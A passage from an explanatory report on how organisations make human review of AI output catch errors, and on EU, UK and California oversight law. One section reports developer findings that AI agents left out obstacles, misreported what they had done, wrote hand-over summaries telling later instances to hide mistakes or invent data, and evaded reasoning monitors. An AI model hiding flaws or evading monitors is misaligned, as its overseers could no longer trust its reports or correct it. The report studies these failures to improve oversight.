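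Some of the gain probably came from better suggestions, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it slightly more accurate. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right, but disappeared in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, radiologists with the list got 95.8% right and those with the reasoning got 94.0%. The groups were also small, with 23 to 30 radiologists each, so they may have differed in skill by chance.

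The experiment is good evidence that the format of a suggestion changes what people do with it, and it is a reason to be wary of lists. The evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps people catch errors is much weaker.

### Length and detail

In that experiment, the list averaged 209 words and the reasoning 189, so length does not explain why people used them so differently. Length matters more with AI agents, which can leave a record of every command, file, tool and change of plan. At 240 words a minute, a 30,000-word record takes just over two hours to read. Few people will try to check a full record, but if the system hides it, nobody can check how the system got its result.

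Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine research tasks. Some agents appeared to have finished a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Reviewers could not detect this from the final number alone, because the worth of a scientific result depends on the method that produced it.

Passi and Singh recommend that developers make it easy to get from an output to the work behind it, and choose what to show according to the field, the task and the user. A biologist who doubts one number in a results file could then open the step that produced it without reading the rest. This advice comes from fieldwork, not from an experiment comparing interfaces. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface of this general kind, and it improved speed but not accuracy.

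### What the output leaves out

A system that chooses what to show can leave out the part that matters. Omissions are especially hard to catch because the supervisor has nothing to check. A supervisor who is told that three files support a conclusion knows to open them, but has no cue to look for a missing fourth file that the report doesn't mention.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A model can therefore behave better and still tell its supervisor less about what went wrong.

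OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduces these omissions. This is encouraging because instructions are easy to add and an employer can write its own. The same model may therefore report its work less fully in software that lacks such instructions.

Other faults in how a model reports its work can change independently. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, a blog post about an earlier OpenAI model, that model gave overconfident answers more often but was much less likely to present partial answers as complete or to make up tool results. OpenAI suspected that flaws in the test explained some of the changes.

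Misreporting was also one reason OpenAI dropped its plan to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in testing the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had and had not done.

Some omissions look deliberate. During long tasks, models write summaries of their work so that a later instance of the model can continue it. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report on incidents that OpenAI disclosed, describes summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol that contained instructions to hide mistakes. One agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Another found that some sources did not match their labels and instructed the next instance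 not to mention the mismatch.

OpenAI detected this behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. Because these figures come from training, they don't show how often real users received a misleading report. They also include only what the monitoring caught. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, so a drop in the detected rate could one day reflect better concealment.

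### When approvals become training data

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by their rates of task completion and user disapproval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that weak supervision could then make the output harder to supervise. An alert supervisor may withhold approval until a plan makes sense, while a tired one may approve any plan that reads smoothly. If developers count both approvals as successes, training can unintentionally favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.

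A simple example shows how strong the incentive to hide flaws could be. Suppose an agent's work is flawed in 20% of tasks, and supervisors reject any work they know is flawed. If the agent always discloses the flaws, supervisors approve 80% of its work. If it never discloses them, an alert supervisor who finds 80% of the flaws approves 84% of the work, and a tired supervisor who finds only 10% approves 98%.

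An agent that doesn't disclose a flaw is more likely to get approval, by 4 percentage points with alert supervisors and 18 with tired ones. A developer could cancel this advantage by penalising the agent whenever a supervisor catches an undisclosed flaw. If an approval is worth 1 point, the penalty has to be 0.25 points with alert supervisors and 9 points with tired ones. Rewarding disclosure directly might work better, but someone would have to establish which flaws the agent knew about.

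Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and do not test it in their position paper. The research they cite supports some of its links. For example, users prefer and trust models that validate them too readily, and they have given favourable ratings to conversations that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. This research does not show that approvals from tired reviewers have changed a model. A direct test would train one copy of a model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired reviewers, then compare how often each copy disclosed its flaws.

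Mitchell and colleagues want developers to audit approvals against independent measures of how well people reviewed the work. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

### What a useful report contains

The evidence on verification suggests that a system should give the supervisor the material that would settle the question, opened at the relevant part. It should also show where it is uncertain about the particular case, list the checks it did not make or could not finish, and identify the judgement left to the supervisor.

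In the benefits renewal, the report might state that the wage on the form does not match the pay slip and that the system has not determined why. It would show the relevant line of the slip beside the form and leave the choice of wage to the worker. The worker could confirm the mismatch in seconds and spend the remaining time deciding which wage to use.

A simpler system that can't read pay slips could still report that it had not compared the slip with the form, so a new worker would know that check remained. But if the same note appeared on every file and only one slip in 50 didn't match the form, workers would learn to ignore the note, as nurses and security staff learn to ignore alarms. Where a system can make a comparison itself, reporting the mismatches it finds is far more useful than putting the same warning on every file.

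Developers ask for much of this in their published guidelines. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should be honest about what they did and did not do, how confident they are, and what mistakes they made. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and ranked a confident wrong answer last. Models do not reliably meet these standards, as the guessing rates and the unreported obstacles show.

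An organisation should therefore not rely on an agent's own account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions. They also suggest giving it tasks it cannot complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file. If the agent returns a summary anyway, its reports need checking too.

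## Ways of organising review so that errors are caught

An employer can decide when a supervisor sees a suggestion, which suggestions a person reviews, and how to test whether the checking works. Researchers have tested some of these choices in experiments, with mixed results, but many others are still proposals.

### Making people think before they accept

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and pauses, known as cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI suggestions in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people usually form a general view of how good the AI is instead of working through each suggestion and its explanation.

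The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, then choose a replacement with a similar flavour and less carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

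| Design | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers and cut acceptance of the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. People with no AI still did much better on those meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no reason to prefer asking people for their own judgement first over making them wait 30 seconds.

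Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on wrong suggestions and lowered it by 5 on right ones. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, forcing would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. The 5-point loss may be partly chance, but any method that makes people more doubtful of every suggestion risks making them reject correct ones.

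Participants found the forcing designs more complex, though not more difficult on average. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which suggests that staff might resist the methods that protect them most. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to change the result.

The researchers also measured "need for cognition", meaning how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. On the whole task, including the replacement, only the upper half gained significantly from forcing when the AI was wrong (from 2% correct to 11%). The lower half went from 3% to 6%. On the ingredient alone, both halves improved by similar amounts, so the gap between them may be smaller than it appears. In a study of 373 participants cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing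 methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### Does it matter who goes first?

Having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's suggestion has been tested more than other forcing methods. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of radiology, people who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were no slower, but when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more independent of the AI but also more stubborn.

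In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a Columbia-led study by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), 153 primary care physicians each assessed 12 skin cases with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Some gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share of "deferential" physicians by 19 percentage points when a language model explained the diagnosis. Final accuracy differed by only about 2 points between the two orders, which could easily be due to chance.

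"Deferential" here means that a physician got no case right when the AI was wrong. This measure is loose because physicians diagnosed only 11.5% of the cases correctly without help. A physician who ignored the AI and met two or three wrong suggestions would have roughly a three-in-four chance of getting all those cases wrong and being counted as deferential. The rise still suggests that order affects how people treat the AI, since the measure is loose for both groups.

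*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians, compared using a customised GPT as a first or second opinion. Clinicians who got the AI's opinion first scored 3 points higher than those who got it second, a difference that chance could explain. Compared with clinicians using conventional resources, the first group scored 9.9 points higher and the second 6.8. In the heart-sound trial, too, having people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's showed no sign of helping. On this evidence, judging first makes people follow the AI less but does not reliably improve their decisions.

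The method adds little time for someone who would have checked the case fully, because a full check already includes forming a view, but it adds far more for someone who would have skimmed. It also leaves a record of what people think unaided, which an organisation can later use to check whether the AI improves their answers.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out another limit. The person and the AI still analyse the case separately, so the person has to work backwards from the AI's answer to understand why it differs. They suggest automating less of the analysis, for example with a system that questions the person's reasoning or sets out evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Their paper is conceptual and does not test these designs.

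### A traffic light beside the recommendation

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without restricting it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June. Seventy-two physicians with training in language models assessed six written cases. They could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

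The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The light's colour depended on the average confidence of three models from different companies. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a registry site, red meant this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green meant all three models were completely confident, and orange meant anything in between.

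Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher overall on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), or about 15 points higher on the three flawed cases if the whole benefit came from those. In the same team's earlier trial, flawed advice in half the cases lowered overall scores by 14 points. The nudge may therefore undo around half of the damage, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

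A red light gives the physician evidence about one particular recommendation, unlike a general instruction to be careful. It also takes almost none of their time.

The light helps only if it tends to turn red beside wrong recommendations. The researchers inserted the errors in the trial, and other models may detect an inserted error more easily than one they would have made themselves. Three models prone to the same mistake would show high confidence in it. The trial also tested both cues together, so we can't tell how much the accuracy figure contributed.

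### Pointing to the decision without suggesting an answer

A system can also tell people that a decision matters and leave the answer to them. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, tested this on about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 titled masters. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only said that the position was critical, or gave no help at all.

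The recommended move helped most at the moment it appeared, but on later moves without help, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. According to INSEAD Knowledge, one player told the researchers, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." The bare notice helped less with the immediate move but led to stronger play afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the notice alone, while weaker players benefited less from it.

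Chess programs are so accurate that the players had almost no wrong suggestions to catch. The experiment is therefore evidence about staying engaged, which a supervisor needs to do in case the help stops or fails, but not about detecting errors. A notice does remove one danger, because it contains no answer that a person could wrongly accept.

In a benefits office, the equivalent would be a notice that a household's income appears to have changed, with no proposed decision. The official would then have to work through the whole case, so the office would save time only on cases without a notice. The office would also need a system that recognises the important cases. If the system sent no notice about one of them, the official might assume that nothing was wrong.

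### Spending a fixed number of checks

Forcing methods and traffic lights do not reduce the number of cases in the queue. An office with more suggestions than it can check has to choose which ones to review, and it can combine several rules to do so. Software makes the comparisons that need no judgement, and people check every high-stakes suggestion, those with the lowest confidence, and a random sample of the rest.

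Suppose an office receives 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are wrong, and has time to check 200 fully. Reviewers recognise every error they check. Software finds 10 suggestions where the form doesn't match the documents, all of them wrong. Another 50 suggestions would stop a household's benefits, and two of these are wrong. The office checks all 60 of these, the 100 other suggestions with the lowest confidence, and a random sample of 40 from the remaining 840.

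| Use of the checks | Checks | Errors caught if low confidence predicts error | Errors caught if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches found by software | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High-stakes suggestions | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Least confident suggestions | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| Random sample of the rest | 40 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Total | 200 | About 40 | About 18 |

Checking 200 suggestions entirely at random would catch 10 errors. The mixed plan catches four times as many if low confidence is a sign of error. If confidence is unrelated to error, the 100 low-confidence checks are no better than random ones, and the mixed plan misses about 32 errors instead of 10. If the system is most confident when it is wrong, and only one error is among the 100 least confident suggestions, the mixed plan catches about 15 errors, fewer than if those 100 checks were random.

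The random sample is mainly for estimating how many errors the other rules miss. One day's 40 checks are too few for this, but samples from 20 days like this one would contain about 10 errors in the good case and 32 in the bad one.

The high-stakes checks also catch few errors, but the two they catch would have cut off a family's food benefits. These checks do not depend on the system's confidence either.

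Mitchell and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI agents. An employer would specify what an agent may do without approval, automate checks that need no judgement, and have people review related actions together once the agent has finished a unit of work. Reviewing a finished batch makes it easier to see how the steps fit together. Actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, would still need approval beforehand.

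### Planted errors as a test of attention

Reviewers also have to stay alert to the cases they do receive. A manager can test this by planting errors and withdrawing any the reviewer misses before they affect anyone. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Some schemes pay people bonuses for finding planted errors, but the method can work without bonuses.

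Measuring one reviewer's catch rate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the estimated rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. With 60 out of 100, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%. A reviewer who checks 40 cases a day, with one planted error in every 40, would need a month to produce 20 results and about five months to produce 100. A team of ten could produce 100 in two weeks. Planted errors are therefore better for detecting a drop in a team's attention than for ranking its members.

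The result also depends on which errors the employer plants. In the experiment with 36 programmers, people resolved some silent defects far more often than others. An employer that planted obvious mistakes would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Past errors that reviewers missed make a harder and more realistic test.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that planted errors can expose weak checking. Whether they also keep people alert for months is less clear.

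### Second reviewers, rotation and work without AI

Some errors are hard for everyone, which limits how much a second reviewer adds. Suppose half the errors are easy, with a 95% chance that a reviewer catches them, and half are hard, with a 25% chance. Each reviewer catches 60% of errors on average, and two working independently catch about 72%, for twice the work. If every error were equally hard to catch, they would catch 84%.

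When two people review the same case, the organisation should keep their reviews separate until both have decided, so that the first does not sway the second. A second review is more useful when the reviewers have different knowledge, for example when one knows the rules and the other knows the household.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting reviewers' workload through enforced breaks, shifts that divide long tasks among several people, and rotation between tasks or between AI-assisted and unaided work. They argue that breaks, rotation, audits and planted errors keep working when a reviewer's judgement is failing, because none of them relies on the reviewer to notice the problem. A self-monitoring course, by contrast, relies on tired reviewers to recognise that they are tired. Shifts add work, because the person taking over must find out what the agent has already done.

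Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skill that checking requires. The time it adds depends on how much time the AI was saving. In the earlier example, an office that fully checked only a well-chosen tenth of cases spent an average of 2.05 minutes a case. If staff decided 5% of cases from scratch at 10 minutes each, the average would rise to about 2.4 minutes. That increase seems reasonable, particularly as the unaided cases also show how well people do without the system. But nobody knows how much practice is enough, and 5% may be too little for rare kinds of case.

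### Which measures have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues include several of these ideas in an inventory compiled from research on automation, psychology and software design, but they did not test the measures. The inventory covers friction at the moment of decision, the choice of what needs approval, monitoring of reviewers, training, scheduling and job design. The table separates the measures that researchers have tried with people using AI from those that remain proposals for this kind of work.

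| Measure | Evidence with AI suggestions or agents |
|---|---|
| Recording a view first | Several experiments: less deference, no consistent gain in accuracy |
| Choosing whether to see the AI's output | One of the three forcing designs in the meal experiment |
| Approving each consequential action | Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Machine checks | Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands |
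| Planted errors | Evidence as a test of attention, not as a way to sustain it |
| Tracking review times and overrides | Activity was a poor guide to which defects programmers caught |
| Training in critical evaluation | All physicians in the 2025 trial had it, so its effect is unknown |
| Questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" | Proposal |
| Reviewing finished batches | Proposal |
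| Breaks, shifts and rotation | Proposal, drawing on research into other automation |
| Regular work without AI | Proposal; the colonoscopy study suggests a need but tested no remedy |
| Keeping reviewers separate from those who gain from approval | Proposal |
| Tracking whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise | New proposal by Mitchell and colleagues |
| Tracking whether an agent's style changes as its user tires | New proposal by Mitchell and colleagues |

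Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine measures, since no single one is enough. That is reasonable, but each measure adds work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can raise cognitive load and harm performance. An office that introduced ten measures at once would also struggle to tell which ones helped.

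### Will people adapt, or better tools solve the problem?

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that the need for such measures will pass as people learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way, and that agents change faster than people can adapt to them. The paper cites users' own reports of fading attention and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

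The last two pieces of evidence are weak, because self-reports come from people who chose to write about the problem, and writing an essay is different from supervising. The argument about pace is stronger. People also need feedback to adapt. Someone who follows a bad search result usually finds out, but a supervisor who approves a silent error may never learn of it. The programmers who learned which defects they had missed did better in the second half of their session, though practice may explain some of that. People may well adapt if their employer shows them their mistakes.

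Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations, logs and interfaces to be enough, and some of their own proposals are tools. But they note that people seldom study every detail of an explanation, that explanations can be wrong or anchor the reviewer's judgement, and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session or supply expertise the reviewer lacks.

The maze experiments show that a tool can help reviewers a lot when it makes checking much easier. But it cannot help a reviewer whose employer allows only a few seconds for each case. An organisation that can make only one change might improve the tool if checking takes too long, or reduce the workload if staff have what they need to check but lack the time.

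### Measuring whether review works

Few organisations know how well their supervision works. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI for analysing publicly available information, calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible practice in its field. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a study with a sample of ten, in which expert reviewers judged deceptive reports about cyber threats to be genuine as often as they did real ones.

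The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is hard to interpret. If a team overrides 6% of suggestions in January and 2% in June, the system may have improved until only 2% of its suggestions are wrong, with the team catching them all. Or 6% may still be wrong, with the team now missing two-thirds of them. The rate alone can't distinguish these cases or show whether the overrides were correct.

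Review times can be misleading in a similar way. A time of 1.2 seconds shows that nobody read the file, but a long time is weak evidence of careful checking. The chess players spent longer on their moves after the AI's help stopped, yet played worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at patterns instead, such as whether reviewers spend more time on more complex work, and whether their times fall while their approval rate stays the same. These patterns can help a manager decide where to look, but reviewers may also speed up because they have become more skilled.

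A better method is to have someone decide a sample of cases again. Suppose a team has handled 1,000 yes-or-no suggestions and overridden 30. An experienced colleague decides all 30, along with a random 200 of the 970 approved cases, without seeing the suggestion or the team's decision. The colleague agrees with 18 of the overrides and disagrees with 12, and finds four errors among the 200 approvals.

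At a rate of four in 200, the 970 approvals would contain about 19 errors. If the colleague is right each time, the system made about 37 errors and the team caught 18, or roughly half. The team also introduced 12 new ones, so review reduced the total only from about 37 to 31. Neither the override rate nor the review times would have shown this.

At 10 minutes a case, this audit takes about 38 hours. Four errors in a sample of 200 are compatible with a total of about 8 to 49 missed errors, so the team's true catch rate could be between about 27% and 70%. Repeating the audit over several months would narrow the range. Where there is no correct answer for comparison, as with a reoffending score, the organisation can measure only how often independent reviewers agree.

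The audit also needs to cover what happened after a reviewer objected. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends tracking the quality of overrides, how often reviewers refer cases upwards, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. A team may identify errors well but still fail to correct them if managers reverse its overrides. More near-miss reports can be a good sign, since staff who fear blame are likely to keep quiet.

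Monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may reuse the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers would then have reason to improve their scores without checking more carefully. Those rewarded for long review times can leave files open on the screen, and those rewarded for overrides can reject correct suggestions. Planted errors and repeat decisions are harder to manipulate because reviewers do not know which cases will count.

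## What the law requires of human oversight

Employers can mostly choose which of these measures to use, but for some decisions the law requires a person to take part. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to have people supervise certain systems. Data protection law restricts decisions made by a machine alone, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a person. This gives organisations a reason to add someone who does very little, and regulators and courts have had to work out how much the person must do before their involvement counts.

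### What a developer must build in

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

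The system must also enable supervisors, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to spot anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

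Sterz and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. Article 14 covers power and knowledge well, but its only provision on self-control concerns awareness of automation bias, and it leaves out intentions. An office could therefore buy a system that meets every requirement on Article 14's list and still have managers who discourage overrides. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a review or minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch.

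The law sets a minimum number of people in one situation, when a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera against a database. At least two competent, trained and authorised people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Working separately stops one checker from swaying the other, but someone who closely resembles the person the police want may still fool both.

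EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. For example, an officer at a small border post may have no colleague free to confirm a match. But a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second check for the people who most need it.

### What an employer must do

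Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions for using the system and monitor how the system works. If the deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

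Article 26 does not mention time. A court could read "necessary support" to include time, since a supervisor with ten seconds for each case can't do much, even with training and authority. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, and an employer would probably cite that freedom to defend a heavy caseload.

If the provider specifies in its instructions that a proper review takes ten minutes, an employer that allows two is arguably not following them. But providers have little commercial reason to specify a time, because a rival that doesn't will seem to save its customers more work.

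The logs may matter most because they can record when a supervisor opened and approved each file. Six months of such records would make a pattern like Cigna's 1.2-second reviews hard to hide. A company that breaches its duties under either article can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

### When the duties begin

Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

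The dates were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the Act, which matters because wording such as "effectively overseen" is open to interpretation. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The new dates are fixed, so the duty of oversight will begin even if no standard covers how to meet it.

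Many existing systems will remain exempt for longer, because the rules apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore keep using a 2025 hiring tool without ever coming under Article 14, as long as nobody redesigns it. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

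### Why a signature does not change the risk class

An employer cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by having a person approve its output, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The Commission describes human oversight as something the Act requires of high-risk systems, so oversight cannot also exempt a system from being classified as high-risk.

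Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists four narrow exceptions, for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepare for an assessment. How people use the output can help show that a system qualifies. For example, software that extracts the contents of CVs may qualify, but software that ranks the candidates does not. A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates their personal characteristics, never qualifies.

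Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a gap in the Act's exceptions to high-risk status. The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies, before the system goes on sale. The exception for pattern-detecting systems assumes that they will not replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review. But a system meant only to support a decision can still lead people to rely on it too much, and outsiders will struggle to show whether it did. The Act's requirement on automation bias applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover exempted ones.

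The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. On 12 November 2026, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to them as a draft. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, expected a final version by the end of the year, while *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, found no formal timetable. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, but does not appear to have published any on Article 14. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guide to the article, *Human oversight guideline*.

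### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, for example by denying them a loan or a job. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

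The article covers any automated processing of personal data, with or without AI. A fixed formula like the one in Australia's Robodebt scheme would probably fall outside the AI Act, which applies only to systems that infer their outputs. The same formula in a European welfare office would still come under the GDPR.

Europe's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a decision still counts as "solely" automated if human oversight is only a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying a computer's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

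The EU Court went further on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA about the score it had given her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

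The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer a loan. The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

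Under this ruling, a loan decision can count as automated even if a bank employee had full formal power to approve the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's requirements on oversight and automation bias and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

The ruling leaves open how strongly a decision must draw on a score. Close agreement between scores and decisions suggests heavy reliance, but a careful reviewer would also agree with a very accurate score nearly every time. Frequent disagreement is easier to interpret. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial clearly did not simply adopt the AI's decisions, since they declined to call back most of the women it rated as highest-risk.

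### Turning "meaningful" into something to check

Regulators and legislators have since tried to describe real involvement in more practical terms. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention lists questions about the reviewer, the technology, the process and the organisation's governance. The authority recognises that too little time or an unclear interface can make a review merely symbolic, even if the reviewer is competent.

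The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is a self-assessment tool for the EU's own institutions. Its questions include whether each operator has a maximum workload per shift, does no other tasks while supervising, and can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Other questions cover whether the institution regularly inserts anomalies to test its operators, tests their decisions without the system, and has more than one person independently check decisions with a high impact on individuals.

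The EDPS does not offer the checklist as proof of legal compliance, and some items are easy to satisfy. An institution can set a workload limit that is far too high, or track how often staff override the system, as the checklist suggests, without learning whether the overrides were right. The questions about inserted anomalies and unaided decisions are more useful because the answers depend on what reviewers can do.

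In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases count as having it. The Act also relaxes the restrictions on automated decisions. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health records, provided that they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

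California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses already using automated tools for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Human involvement exempts a tool only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must tell people before using the tool, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. California's definition of human involvement therefore includes analysing the output, while Article 26 of the AI Act mainly describes the kind of person who should do so.

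### An officer with two minutes per file

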